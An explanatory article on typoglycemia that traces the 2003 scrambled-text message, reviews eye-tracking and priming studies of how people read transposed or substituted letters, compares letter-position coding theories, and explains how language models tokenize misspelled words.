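# Scrambled and misspelled text as a probe of how language models read

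## What can misspelled text show about a reader?

Typoglycemia is the popular name for people's ability to read words whose inner letters are out of order. The name, a blend of "typo" and "hypoglycemia", appeared in some copies of a message in scrambled English that spread across the internet in September 2003. By then psychologists had been using misspelled words to study reading for decades. Researchers now also use them to study how language models read. These models are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

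Whoever wrote the message credited "a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" with showing that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are". The writer added that only the first and last letters had to be in place, because the mind reads a word as a whole and not letter by letter. In *Spelling matters?*, Quinion (2003) counted 159 copies posted to online discussion groups on 12 September alone, and presumed that the reference to research was spurious. *RDIAENG*, a post on the blog languagehat, included a version that credited only "an Elingsh uinervtisy".

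Cambridge did have a large group working on language and the brain, at the Medical Research Council's Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. Matt Davis, who worked there, learned of the message from a journalist looking for its source, and he knew of no such study in the city. In a letter to the magazine *New Scientist*, Graham Rawlinson recalled his 1976 doctoral work at Nottingham, in which randomising the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. One fast reader had noticed only four or five errors in a full page. *Letter-order Study* (Sanchez, 2003) dates the letter to 29 May 1999. Rawlinson was responding to research by Kourosh Saberi and a colleague on speech in which short stretches were played backwards. A commenter on languagehat remembered an earlier scrambled text, from spring 2003, that named both Saberi and *New Scientist*, so the letter probably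 inspired the September message. It is not known why the message named Cambridge instead of Nottingham.

### Rawlinson's method

The message is poor evidence about reading. In the sentence that ends "raed it wouthit porbelm", eight of the 15 words are spelled correctly. Two words elsewhere break the author's rule, since "iprmoetnt" has an e that "important" lacks, and "rscheearch" has an extra c and h. Someone who reads the message easily might be relying on the letters, on the correctly spelled short words, or on a guess about what such a message will say.

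Rawlinson (1976), in *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, tried to separate these possibilities in about 36 experiments on adults and children. In one comparison, Rawlinson kept the first two and last two letters of every word in a passage. One group read the passage with the middle letters in random order, and another read it with x's in their place. For example, "problem" might become "prlobem" for the first group and "prxxxem" for the second. Both spellings show the word's length and its four outer letters, but only "prlobem" also shows which letters belong in the middle, though not their positions. If people read the random version more easily, the misplaced letters must help them, and if they read both versions equally well, those letters help no more than x's do.

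The comparison is flawed because random order sometimes puts a letter back in its original place. In one experiment, Rawlinson corrected for this by leaving the same letters legible in the x version. Other variations tested the role of visual shape. One group read passages in which the wrong letters looked like the right ones, such as d for b, and another read passages with replacements that were harder to confuse, such as u for b.

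Rawlinson concluded that readers identify middle letters largely independently of their position, and that larger units matter only at the beginnings and ends of words. Reviewers rejected the papers Rawlinson drew from the thesis, and Rawlinson called the conclusions open to question. Later experimenters kept using scrambled text, but when they tracked readers' eyes, they found that scrambling does slow people down, contrary to the claim of "little or no effect".

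The method is to damage one kind of information in a text, leave another kind intact, and observe what the reader can still do. The damaged versions need to be carefully matched. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* (Lee, Pagán and colleagues, 2024) compared "mnokey" with "markey" as distortions of "monkey". Both change the second and third letters, but only "mnokey" keeps all the original letters, so a difference in how people read the two can be attributed to letter identity rather than the number of wrong positions. If someone can read "prlobem", the remaining information was enough, but this doesn't show that people use only that information when the spelling is correct.

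### Seven ways to misspell a word

A perturbation is a deliberate or accidental change to a text's spelling that keeps the intended meaning. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) divides perturbations into four commonly used types: insertion, deletion, substitution and reordering. The table splits reordering in two and adds a couple of errors that people make for recognisable reasons.

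| Perturbation | "problem" becomes | What survives | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transposition | porblem | All seven letters, the length, both end letters | The order of two letters |
| Internal scrambling | plerobm | All seven letters, the length, both end letters | The order of the five inner letters |
| Substitution | prodlem | The length, and six letters in their places | The identity of one letter |
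| Insertion | probklem | All seven letters in the right sequence | The length, and the position of every letter after the k |
| Deletion | prblem | Six letters in the right sequence | The length; one letter is missing |
| Keyboard slip | problrm | The length, six letters in their places, and a clue: r is next to e on the keyboard | The identity of one letter |
| Phonetic spelling | problum | The length, six letters in their places, and roughly the sound | The identity of one letter |

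"Problrm" and "problum" each have one wrong letter in the same place. But someone who sounds words out will get further with "problum", while someone who types a lot may immediately recognize "problrm" as a slip onto the key next to "e". Phonetic spellings can also differ much more from the original, as "fone" does from "phone".

The position of the error also matters. "Rpoblem" and "problme" are transpositions like "porblem", but they change the word's first or last letter, and "pborlem" swaps two letters that are not neighbours. Internal scrambling leaves words of three letters or fewer unchanged. In a four-letter word it can only swap the middle pair, which occasionally produces a different real word, as in the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's example of "salt" and "slat". A reader who sees "slat" can tell only from the rest of the sentence that the writer meant "salt". Most misspellings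 leave some evidence in the word form, which is the word's own letters or tokens, and some in the context, which is the surrounding words.

Experimenters also choose how much of a text to damage. The typo rate is the share of words or characters they alter. Altering one character in ten at random damages about four in ten five-letter words, so a "10 per cent" rate means much heavier damage when it counts characters than when it counts words.

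### How a person takes in text

A reader's eyes rest on one spot for roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second, a pause called a fixation, and then jump about seven to nine letters along the line. Readers take in almost nothing during the jump. They fixate about 70 per cent of the words and skip the rest, which are mostly short or predictable. Between 10 and 15 per cent of the jumps are regressions, or jumps back to earlier text. An experimenter can use long fixations and extra regressions to find where a reader had trouble, even if the reader never noticed a misspelling.

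During a fixation, readers of English can identify words across a span of three or four letters to the left and six or seven to the right, according to earlier work summarised by Lee and colleagues. Most words fit inside that span, so people might read the letters of a word either all at once or from left to right. On one left-to-right account, each letter takes 10 to 25 milliseconds before the next begins. *Letters in words are read simultaneously, not in left-to-right sequence* (Adelman, Marquis and Sabatos-DeVito, 2010) tested the idea by flashing four-letter words between rows of hash marks and asking people to choose between two alternatives. It concluded that readers start on all the letters at once. *Visual word recognition* (White, Palmer and Boynton, 2019) argues from experiments with pairs of briefly flashed words that people can recognise only one word at a time, while other researchers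 hold that people process several in parallel.

*Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification* (Massol and Grainger, 2025) tests a theory that the stages of reading overlap. A reader starts to consider possible words before identifying all the letters, and those possible words then help identify the letters. Words and the sentence influence each other in the same way. If the theory is right, context can contribute while the reader is still working out the word form, so the reader can use a sensible sentence as well as the letters to recognize a misspelled word.

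### How a language model takes in text

Before a language model receives text, a fixed program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often whole common words and otherwise pieces of rarer ones. Developers build the list of possible tokens in advance, largely from character sequences that recur in a large sample of text. Each token on the list has a number, and the model receives a series of these numbers rather than an image of the page or, ordinarily, the individual letters.

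Tsuji and colleagues give the example of "young", which is a single token. Inserting an e produces the misspelling "youneg", which is split into two tokens, "you" and "neg". A person can still see "young" with an extra letter, but the model's input no longer contains the number for "young". It contains the number for a common pronoun and the number for a fragment that also begins "negative". The model can connect those two tokens to "young" only through what it learned in training.

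That work happens in the layers, a stack of processing steps, and many models have a few dozen of them. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token. Each layer then revises the list, and the version at a given layer is called the token's hidden state. The revision has two parts. In the first, called attention, the model calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from their hidden states accordingly. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each weighing relevance differently. In the second part, a feed-forward network, whose units are called neurons, transforms each hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to build a reply.

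Tsuji and colleagues gave models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and checked whether the next word was "cygnet". Then they inserted stray characters into the important words. To get from "a youneg swan" to "cygnet", a model has to build something close to the meaning of "young" from "you" and "neg", with "swan" as context. But "swan" comes later in the phrase, and in models of this type a hidden state can draw only on its own token and earlier ones. The hidden states for "you" and "neg" therefore don't change when "swan" arrives. The model can combine them with "swan" only from that token on, whereas a person can reread "youneg" after seeing "swan".

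Tsuji and colleagues also needed a control like Rawlinson's x's. A typo changes a word's spelling and usually increases its number of tokens, and either change might disturb the model. So they prepared a third version of each definition, with the correct spelling split into as many tokens as the misspelled one. For example, the misspelling "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg", so they split "young" into "y" and "oung". A difference in results between these two versions cannot come from the token count alone.

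### Comprehension and safety behaviour

A model's comprehension is how much of the intended meaning it recovers. Researchers measure it by asking the model to restore the correct text or to answer questions about the damaged text. These measures can disagree, because a model may answer a question correctly from general knowledge without recognizing the crucial word, or may restore a sentence perfectly and then reason badly about it.

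Safety behaviour means refusing harmful requests, avoiding harmful content and giving cautious advice where harm is possible, for instance to someone who describes the symptoms of a heart attack. Refusal is the most familiar kind. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on ratings that score a refusal above a harmful answer. This training adjusts the model's internal numerical settings so that a refusal becomes the more likely reply to such requests.

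An experimenter can add typos to a harmful request and record whether the model still understands it and whether the model still refuses. If comprehension and refusal fail at the same typo rate, the typos may simply have made the request unreadable, and a model that cannot read a request cannot carry it out. If refusals drop while comprehension holds, refusal must depend on something in the text that comprehension does not need. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs both measurements on the same requests at the same typo rate.

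## How much does scrambling slow a human reader?

The 2003 message contains four testable claims: the order of letters in a word doesn't matter, only the first and last letters have to be in place, people can read the result without a problem, and they can do this because the mind takes in each word as a whole. *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) tested the first claim by timing people as they read.

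Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Some sentences were normal. In the rest, every content word of five letters or more had two adjacent letters swapped. Content words are the nouns, verbs and other words that carry most of the meaning. The altered words made up about 40 per cent of the text. The swapped letters were inside the word ("probelm"), at its end ("problme") or at its beginning ("rpoblem").

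| Place of the transposition | Words per minute | Fixations per sentence | Average fixation | Regressions, as a share of fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 255 | 10.4 | 236 ms | 15.0% |
| Inside the word | 227 | 11.4 | 244 ms | 17.6% |
| End | 189 | 12.6 | 246 ms | 17.5% |
| Beginning | 163 | 13.0 | 259 ms | 21.5% |

Transposed letters slowed the students in every position, so the first claim is false. Reading speed fell by 11 per cent when the transposition was inside the word, 26 per cent when it was at the end and 36 per cent when it was at the beginning. The manuscript gives the first loss as 12 per cent, but the two reading rates work out at 11, the figure Matt Davis also uses on the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's page about the message.

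Most of the delay came from extra fixations. With internal transpositions, the students made about 10 per cent more fixations, while the average fixation lasted only 3 per cent longer. They still answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, although half of them said they had not understood a few words.

The message probably slows readers by more than 11 per cent. Rayner and colleagues left function words and short words unchanged, and they expected a greater slowdown if they had altered every word. They also moved only two letters in each word they altered, whereas the message has words such as "aoccdrnig", in which most of the inner letters of "according" have moved.

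### Wrong order and wrong letters

Transposing letters slows readers less than substituting them. In *Reading mutilated text*, a 1975 experiment that Rayner and colleagues summarise, Rayner and Kaiser replaced letters within words. Reading took twice as long as normal when the new internal letters looked like the old ones, as in "pncblem" for "problem", and three times as long when they looked different, as in "prkylem". Dissimilar letters also tripled reading time at the end of the word ("problky") and quadrupled it at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Comprehension suffered in every condition except the one with similar-looking internal letters. By comparison, the Durham students took 1.12 times as long as normal with internal transpositions and 1.56 times as long with transpositions at the beginning.

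Readers found "prkylem" much harder than "probelm" even though the rest of the sentence was the same, so they must have been using the letters as well as the context. "Probelm" contains every letter of "problem", and knowing which letters are there seems to give readers most of what they need. Exact order also helps, since the transposition still slowed them down. "Pncblem" was easier than "prkylem", which suggests that even a wrong letter can help if it has roughly the right shape.

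These figures come from separate experiments with different readers, so the ratio between them is only approximate. Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in the same 100 people. While the reader is looking at one word, the next word is misspelled, and the computer corrects it as the eyes jump towards it. The reader gets only a preview of the misspelling, in peripheral vision, and usually doesn't notice the change. Readers then looked at the word for an average of 250 milliseconds if the preview had been correct, 7 milliseconds longer if two letters had been transposed and 40 milliseconds longer if two letters had been replaced.

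### The first and last letters

The second claim is partly true. Transpositions at either end of a word slowed the Durham students more than transpositions inside it, so the outer letters are the most important ones to keep in place. But keeping them in place is not enough, because "prkylem" has the right first and last letters and still tripled reading time.

The first and last letters of a word matter partly because they are easier to see. Letters are harder to make out when other letters crowd them on both sides, and the first and last letters each have a space on one side. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes how Johnson and Eisler tested this in 2012 by filling the spaces between words with hash signs. The last letter then mattered no more than the inner letters, but the first letter still mattered more.

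That advantage does not come from the preview, even though the beginning of the next word is the part nearest to the reader's gaze. The four researchers who ran the Durham experiment showed this in another study, which *Parafoveal processing and transposed‐letter effects in dyslexic reading* (Kirkby, Barrington and colleagues, 2022) summarises. They prevented any preview by replacing all the text to the right of the word being read with x's, and transpositions at the beginning still did more harm than internal ones. The first letters may matter because they narrow down the possible words, or because readers use them to begin working out the sound.

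### How much of a mess can people read?

According to the message, the letters between the first and the last "can be a toatl mses". Davis tested this by applying the message's rule to three sentences from BBC News. The first, which Davis found the easiest, begins "A vheclie epxledod at a plocie cehckipont near the UN haduqertares". The second is harder: "Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs tihs yaer hvae seezueqd the inmcoes of mnay pneosenirs". The third is about a doctor who has admitted "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet who deid aetfr a hatospil durg blendur". The answers are a vehicle that exploded at a police checkpoint near the UN headquarters, council tax increases that have squeezed the incomes of many pensioners, and the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient who died after a hospital drug blunder.

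Davis ranked the sentences by personal impression, without timing anyone, but the reader can check the order. All three sentences keep the first and last letters of each word in place, so something else must make the first one easy. In that sentence, Davis also kept each letter in its own half of the word, whereas in the other two the inner letters could move anywhere between the ends.

Davis and colleagues listed other properties that make the message easy to read. Short words change little or not at all, and most function words are short, so the grammar survives and helps the reader predict what kind of word comes next. Readers hardly notice that these words are correct, because they pay them little attention. People asked to find a particular letter in a text are more likely to miss it in a function word.

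Scrambled words are also harder to read when the letters move further. Davis considered "porbelm" easier than "pborlem", and Blythe, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Reading transposed text*, later found the same pattern with an eye tracker. They swapped letters in words such as "ligament" that were next to each other ("liagment") or further apart ("limagent" and "lieamgnt"), and reading times rose with the distance. Even swapping adjacent letters can make a compound word much harder to read if the swap crosses the boundary between its parts. In an experiment that Rayner and colleagues mention, "susnhine" was harder than "sunhsine" because it mixes letters from "sun" with letters from "shine".

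Davis also thought that the writer had preserved the sound of the words, for example by choosing "toatl" over "ttaol" for "total". But Blythe and colleagues found that swapping a consonant with a vowel, as in "fromat" for "format", slowed readers more than swapping two consonants or two vowels. "Toatl", "frist" and "wrod" all swap a consonant with a vowel, so they were probably not the easiest misspellings the writer could have chosen.

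The message is fairly predictable, which also helps. Blythe and colleagues showed people misspelled words on their own and asked them to tell these apart from meaningless strings. Accuracy was especially poor when the swapped letters had another letter between them. Within a sentence, readers can use context and look at a word more than once. Familiar words are probably easier too. *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* reviews an experiment in which transpositions had larger effects on rare words than on common ones. This may be part of why "magltheuansr" is hard to read.

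Lastly, none of the scrambled words in the message's easiest sentence spells a different word, an accident that can make a text ambiguous. Clive Tooth, a correspondent of Davis's, composed "The sprehas had ponits and patles". It could mean that the sherpas had pitons and plates, or that the shapers had points and pleats, and Tooth found three more readings. Words that share their letters can interfere with each other even when they are spelled correctly. *An inhibitory influence of transposed letter neighbors on eye movements during reading* found longer reading times when a sentence contained two such words, like "calm" and "clam".

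So the third claim holds for some texts and fails for others that follow the same rule. These experiments did not measure how much each of Davis's properties helps people read the message, and several of the properties occur together, since short words are also mostly common and predictable.

### Effort felt and effort measured

Many people who read the message feel that they read it at full speed. Rawlinson's fast reader, who noticed so few of the errors, presumably felt the same. Davis warned that this impression may not match what an eye tracker records. *Reading without spaces* (Mirault, Snell and Grainger, 2019) reports both readers' impressions and eye-tracking data from an experiment that also removed the spaces between words.

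The experimenters wrote 104 French sentences of seven words each. In half the trials, they swapped two adjacent consonants in three of the seven words, leaving the first two and last two letters in place. They also printed half the sentences without spaces. Thirty-two students read the sentences silently, then rated the difficulty of each kind of text from 0 to 100. Another 20 read them aloud, with four seconds for each, so that the experimenters could hear whether the readers had recognized the intended words.

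| Text | Silent reading time per sentence | Difficulty rating | Speed aloud, words per minute | Words correct aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,875 ms | 1 | 157 | 99% |
| Letters transposed | 2,107 ms | 19 | 133 | 94% |
| No spaces | 3,198 ms | 30 | 103 | 85% |
| No spaces, letters transposed | 3,504 ms | 69 | 72 | 70% |

With normal spacing, the transpositions slowed silent reading by 12 per cent. This is almost exactly the increase in reading time found at Durham, where a similar share of the words had internal transpositions. Without spaces, the transpositions disrupted reading more, and people reading aloud got nearly a third of the altered words wrong. Some of these errors may not be failures of understanding, because the most common was pronouncing the misspelling as written, which the experimenters counted as wrong even if the reader knew the intended word.

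Readers' ratings did not rise in proportion to their reading times. Removing the spaces from a normal sentence added 1,323 milliseconds to its reading time and 28 points to its rating. At the same ratio, the 232 milliseconds that transpositions added to spaced text would have raised the rating by about 5 points, but it rose by 18. Transpositions added about a third more time in text without spaces than in spaced text, but more than twice as many points.

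People have no direct sense of how long they spend on each word. At Durham, internal transpositions added one fixation to a sentence that already took about ten, and 8 milliseconds to the average fixation. A reader is unlikely to notice either. Readers probably do notice the occasional word they can't recognise at once, or an obvious misspelling. If so, a text could feel effortless despite many small delays, or harder than its reading time suggests because of a few such words. The French readers also gave their ratings at the end, when they could compare all four kinds of text, which may have exaggerated the differences.

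People can therefore read the message "wouthit porbelm" in the sense that they understand it and may not feel any strain, but they read it more slowly than correctly spelled text.

### Older readers, dyslexic readers and good spellers

All of these readers were young adults, and nearly all were students. Older people see fine detail less well, and crowding affects them more, so they might rely more on the outer letters of a word. Warrington and colleagues gave 80 English sentences to 20 people with an average age of 20 and 20 with an average age of 69, transposing two letters in every word of five or more letters.

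Both groups understood the text. They answered 94 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly. When the experimenters later asked them to circle any words they had not understood, 31 of the 40 circled none of the transposed words. In the same task, they circled nine out of ten random strings such as "eoynam".

Internal transpositions added 9 per cent to the younger group's reading time and 14 per cent to the older group's, a difference that could be due to chance. Transpositions at the end of a word added about 25 per cent for both groups. The groups clearly differed only when the transposition was at the beginning, which added 36 per cent for the younger readers and 47 per cent for the older ones. The younger readers' 36 per cent increase was about 220 milliseconds per altered word, roughly the length of one extra fixation.

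The older readers spent this extra time rereading. In a second experiment, with 40 new people, the computer corrected each misspelling as soon as the reader's eyes had moved past it. Transpositions at the beginning of a word now added 33 per cent for younger readers and 30 per cent for older ones. Older people seem to recognise a scrambled word as readily as younger people do, but check it more carefully afterwards.

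Dyslexia has a different effect. Kirkby and colleagues tested 25 students with dyslexia and 26 without, using hidden previews like those of Lee and colleagues. Until the reader's eyes reached the word "nearly", the screen showed "nearly", "enarly" or "acarly" in its place.

Students without dyslexia looked at the word for 253 milliseconds after a correct preview, 261 after a preview with the right letters in the wrong order, and 286 after one with wrong letters, so they benefited from the right letters even when the order was wrong. For students with dyslexia the times were 298, 337 and 340, so a preview with the right letters in the wrong order was barely better than one with wrong letters. The benefit did appear in a later measure that includes the time readers spend going back to earlier words, so dyslexic readers can use misplaced letters, but more slowly. The experiment altered only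 the first two letters, where mistakes disrupt reading most, and only in previews, so it doesn't show how much longer a dyslexic person would take to read a whole page of scrambled text.

Among people without dyslexia, the effect of skill is uncertain. Mirault and colleagues found that transpositions interfered more with readers who had larger vocabularies or spelled better. These readers were faster on normal text but lost much of that lead when the letters were out of order. Lee and colleagues gave 100 readers a long series of tests, including vocabulary, spelling and comprehension. High scorers recognised words faster, but transpositions disrupted everyone about equally. The results may differ because Mirault's French readers looked straight at the misspellings, while Lee's English readers only glimpsed them in advance. Lee and colleagues also summarise an experiment with children in which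 transpositions disrupted the better readers less, the opposite of what Mirault and colleagues found.

### Letters or whole words?

The fourth claim was that people can read scrambled words because the mind takes in "the wrod as a wlohe". People do not normally read a word one letter at a time, except in a rare condition that can follow a brain injury. The overall look of a word also seems to matter. Davis cites evidence that "CaSe MiXiNg" slows readers substantially. But Davis also describes a 2003 experiment by Pelli and colleagues, in which people tried to recognise words through visual noise, like static on a television. They did no better than they would have by identifying each letter separately. Someone who could recognise the word from its shape alone would have done better.

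Scrambled text is some evidence against the writer's explanation that people recognise words mainly by their outline. Scrambling can change a word's outline by moving tall letters, such as the l in "porbelm". If people did rely mainly on outline, "porbelm" would be harder to read than it is.

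## How do people recognise a word whose letters are out of order?

Someone who reads "jugde" as "judge" must have the word stored in a form that still matches when two letters are swapped. Psychologists call this form a letter-position code. It records a word's letters and their order, and theories differ over how strictly it records the order. Nobody can observe the code directly, so experimenters measure how quickly people respond to different misspellings and work out which code would produce those times.

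### Jugde and jupte

In a lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters on a screen and presses one key if it is a word and another if it is not. Perea, Baciero and colleagues (2021), in *Do Grading Gray Stimuli Help to Encode Letter Position?*, gave 36 students this task with misspellings of 120 five-letter words. The students took much longer to reject strings like "jugde" than strings like "jupte", and more often mistook them for real words. Both misspellings change the third and fourth letters of "judge", but only "jugde" keeps the d and the g. This difference in speed and accuracy is called the transposed-letter effect.

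A person looking at "jugde" has time to unscramble it on purpose. Masked priming prevents this. A row of hash marks appears for about half a second, then a lowercase string, called the prime, for about 50 milliseconds, then a string in capitals in the same place. People decide whether the capitals spell a word. They are usually unaware of the prime, but they decide faster if it was similar enough to the word.

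*Transposed-letter confusability effects in masked form priming* (Perea and Lupker, 2003) found that people responded to USHER 30 milliseconds faster after "uhser", which swaps two letters, than after "ufner", which replaces them. When the last two letters were changed instead, the advantage of "ushre" over "ushno" was only 13 milliseconds. This fits the eye-tracking results, in which transpositions at the end of a word slowed readers more than internal ones.

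The two letters need not be neighbours. In *Can CANISO activate CASINO?*, Perea and Lupker found an advantage of about 20 milliseconds when two consonants swapped places across a vowel, but none when two vowels swapped places across a consonant. Most of the theories below do not distinguish vowels from consonants, so they need an addition to explain this difference.

### Why fixed slots fail

The best-known early models of word recognition had a separate slot for each position in a word. *A backwards glance at words* (Davis and Lupker, 2017) gives the example of "cat", which such a model stores as C in slot 1, A in slot 2 and T in slot 3. "Act" has the same letters but matches "cat" only in slot 3.

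A slot model wrongly predicts that "jugde" and "jupte" will prime JUDGE equally well, because both match "judge" in slots 1, 2 and 5. It also ranks "judpe", which has four letters in place, above "jugde". But a hidden "jugde" speeds up the response by about 11 milliseconds even to COURT, a word related to "judge" only in meaning, while a hidden "judpe" has no reliable effect.

### Noisy positions

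One repair is the overlap model, published by Gomez, Ratcliff and Perea in 2008, which keeps the slots but lets each letter support several positions at once. *Integrating word-form representations with global similarity computation in recognition memory* explains this with the d in "badge", which supports the third position most and the first and fifth least, so that its support forms a bell curve around its true place. The width of the curve can vary with position, so the model can place the first letter more exactly than the others.

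Suppose, for illustration, that a letter gives 0.7 units of support to its own position and 0.15 to each neighbouring one. "Judge" then scores 5 × 0.7, or 3.5. "Jugde" scores 2.4, with 2.1 from the j, u and e, and 0.15 each from the d and g, which are one place away from their correct positions. "Jupte" scores only 2.1 because the p and t add nothing. The model also explains why moving letters further disrupts recognition more, since a letter two or three places away gives its correct position almost no support.

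Models that blur letter positions have trouble with repeated letters. *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition* points out that nothing in such a model stops one letter from counting twice, so the single n in "diner" can support both n's in "dinner". To fit data on repeated letters, the overlap model had to include a bias in how people choose between answers.

### Ordered pairs

Other models store a word as ordered pairs of letters, without recording each letter's position. The pairs are called open bigrams because other letters can come between the two. "Judge" has ten: JU, JD, JG, JE, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE. "Jugde" shares all but DG, because its g comes before its d. "Jupte" shares only JU, JE and UE. The most cited version of the theory leaves out pairs with more than two letters between them. This removes JE, so "jugde" shares eight of the nine remaining pairs and "jupte" shares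 two.

In this code a reversed pair doesn't count as a match, so "tac" is no more similar to "cat" than "dov" is, even though "tac" has the same letters as "cat" and the same middle letter. But "frgt" is a good match for "forget", because all six of its pairs occur in the full word.

Lee and colleagues describe a theory in which people acquire this code as they learn to read. Children who sound out words need the exact order of the letters. With practice, they start to use two faster routes, one that still codes exact positions and one that uses open bigrams. If the theory is right, tolerance of transpositions should grow with reading skill during childhood, and several experiments have found that it does.

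### Spatial coding

Colin Davis (not the Matt Davis who analysed the Cambridge message) proposed a third kind of code. For each letter of a stored word, his model calculates how far the letter on the page is from its position in that word. If the reader sees "jugde" and the stored word is "judge", the differences are 0 for J, U and E, +1 for D and −1 for G. The model centres a hump on each of these numbers and adds the humps together, and the height of the highest point measures how well the words match. The humps for D and G are wide enough to overlap the three at zero and raise the peak. "Jupte" produces only the three at zero, so it matches "judge" less well.

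The highest point doesn't have to be at zero. In "unhappy", each letter of "happy" is two places later than in "happy" alone, so all five humps line up at +2 and the peak is just as tall. The overlap model measures positions from the start of the string, so it would give a much poorer match.

In Davis's model, stored words compete, so a good match alone does not ensure recognition. "Cartnel", a scrambling of "central", also partly activates "cartel", which can then suppress "central".

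### Evidence that builds up over time

Norris and Kinoshita's Bayesian Reader starts from the idea that a reader has only a vague impression at first of what the letters are and where they are, and that both become clearer with time. The model keeps updating the probability of each word by Bayes' rule:

P(word | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | word) × P(word)

The last term is the word's probability before the reader sees any letters, so readers need less evidence to recognise common words. In lexical decision, the model classifies a string as a word once the probability that it is one reaches a threshold such as 0.95. A glimpse of "jugde" suggests a d and a g somewhere in the middle, which fits JUDGE well. That evidence still counts when JUDGE then appears in capitals, so it takes less new evidence to reach the threshold.

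In a rival model by Adelman, a word remains a candidate until something contradicts it. "Jupte" contradicts JUDGE as soon as the reader identifies either the p or the t. "Jugde" contradicts it only after the reader has identified both the d and the g and worked out which comes first, so JUDGE remains a candidate for longer.

### Reversing the inside of a word

All of these theories except fixed slots explain why "jugde" is a better prime than "jupte". To distinguish between the theories, Davis and Lupker needed a misspelling for which the theories predict different results. They noticed that a sentence beginning "Is the cgdirbmae eiaml a ccerrot doitpircsen", which reverses the inner letters of each word, obeys the Cambridge message's rule but is harder to read than the message.

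The experiments used eight-letter words such as COMPUTER, with "cetupmor" as the prime and "cifagnar" as the control. Both strings keep the word's first and last letters. If the code only counts open bigrams with at most two letters between them, "computer" has 18, and "cetupmor" shares none of them. Without that limit it would share 13 of 28, but earlier priming experiments had ruled out that version of the code. In the spatial code, "cetupmor" is a moderate match for "computer", because the c and r are in place, the p and u are one place away, and the other four letters are three or five places away.

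Davis and Lupker ran computer simulations of each theory and then tested 24 students. In a second experiment, with 32 students, they also flashed the target word for 33 milliseconds before the prime. Readers therefore start to recognise the target before the prime appears, and a moderately similar prime can sustain that process while a dissimilar one cannot.

| Theory | Predicted advantage of "cetupmor" over "cifagnar" | Predicted advantage when the target is flashed first |
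|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots | 0 | 0 |
| Open bigrams | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial coding | 3 cycles | 20 cycles |
| Adelman's model | 13 ms | Not simulated |
| Bayesian Reader | 52 ms | Not simulated |
| Students' result | 4 ms | 23 ms |

A cycle is one step of the simulation. The students' 4 milliseconds could easily be chance, but the 23 could not. The first result counts heavily against the Bayesian Reader and only mildly against Adelman's model, which predicted a small effect. The second counts against the slot and open-bigram models. Only spatial coding fits both results, though Davis was testing his own model.

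A third experiment used a task that depends less on competition between words. Sixty students saw a word for one second, then a hidden prime, then a word in capitals, and judged whether the two visible words were the same. They were 29 milliseconds faster after "cetupmor" than after "cifagnar". Kinoshita and Norris had used this task in *Transposed letter priming of prelexical orthographic representations* and found that transposed primes helped just as much with made-up words as with real ones. The flexibility must therefore arise before the reader matches the letters to a known word.

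Open-bigram models might be able to explain this effect with changes. Carol Whitney, who developed one such model, suggested that the flashed word might leave behind its first four letters, which the prime then completes as "comppmor", a string with six of the 18 pairs. Davis and Lupker reply that a new string normally erases the one before it, and that six pairs are probably too few for an effect of this size. Another version lets a reversed pair count a little, so that "ut" gives weak support to TU. This version gives "cetupmor" a match of only 0.25 with "computer", and nobody had simulated whether that would be enough. It also makes the theory more like the noisy-position models it was meant to replace.

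### Imprecise vision or a code for letters

If people confuse "jugde" with "judge" because the eye locates objects imprecisely, they should make similar mistakes with any row of familiar shapes. In *Evidence for Letter-Specific Position Coding Mechanisms*, Massol, Duñabeitia and colleagues (2013) showed 32 Spanish speakers pairs of six-character strings and asked whether the two were identical. The strings consisted of consonants, digits or symbols such as % and &, so none contained a recognisable word.

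People missed the change 52 per cent of the time when two neighbouring consonants had swapped places, and 20 per cent of the time when two consonants had been replaced. This difference of 33 percentage points was larger than the 22 points for digits or the 16 for symbols. Imprecise vision alone doesn't explain why the difference was largest for letters, the most familiar characters. For letters, it shrank steadily as the transposed characters moved apart, to 14 points with one character between them and 8 with two. For digits and symbols, it fell once the characters were no longer neighbours, but didn't reliably change after that.

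Making the order easier to see does not help much either. Perea and colleagues shaded the letters of each string from light to dark, so that each letter's shade also indicated its position, but the transposed-letter effect stayed the same. They also describe earlier experiments by Marcet and others, in which highlighting the critical letters in "cholocate" reduced the effect to 109 milliseconds. Showing the letters one at a time, for a fifth of a second each, still left an effect of 75 milliseconds.

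Some evidence favours a general visual cause. The effect of transposing letters is minimal in braille, and in one masked-priming experiment transpositions had much the same effect with letters, digits and symbols. Both causes may operate. *Effects of horizontal displacement and inter-character spacing on transposed-character effects* sets out a model with two levels. The first records roughly where each character is relative to the point the eyes are fixed on, with more error for characters further from that point. The second uses that record to encode the order of the letters, regardless of where the word appears on the page.

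### A code made of letter shapes

Readers found "pncblem", whose replacement letters look like the originals, much easier to read than "prkylem". All these theories treat wrong letters alike, whatever they look like, although the Bayesian Reader allows for some uncertainty about a letter's identity. In *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020) built a model that starts from the shapes of letters and has no separate record of their order.

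They first asked 16 people to find one odd letter among 15 identical ones. The longer the search took, the more alike the two letters must look. From these times they constructed ten artificial neurons, each with a fixed response to every letter, so that similar letters produced similar responses. A neuron's response to a string is a weighted sum of its responses to the letters. For two letters A and B, it is

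r(AB) = w₁r(A) + w₂r(B)

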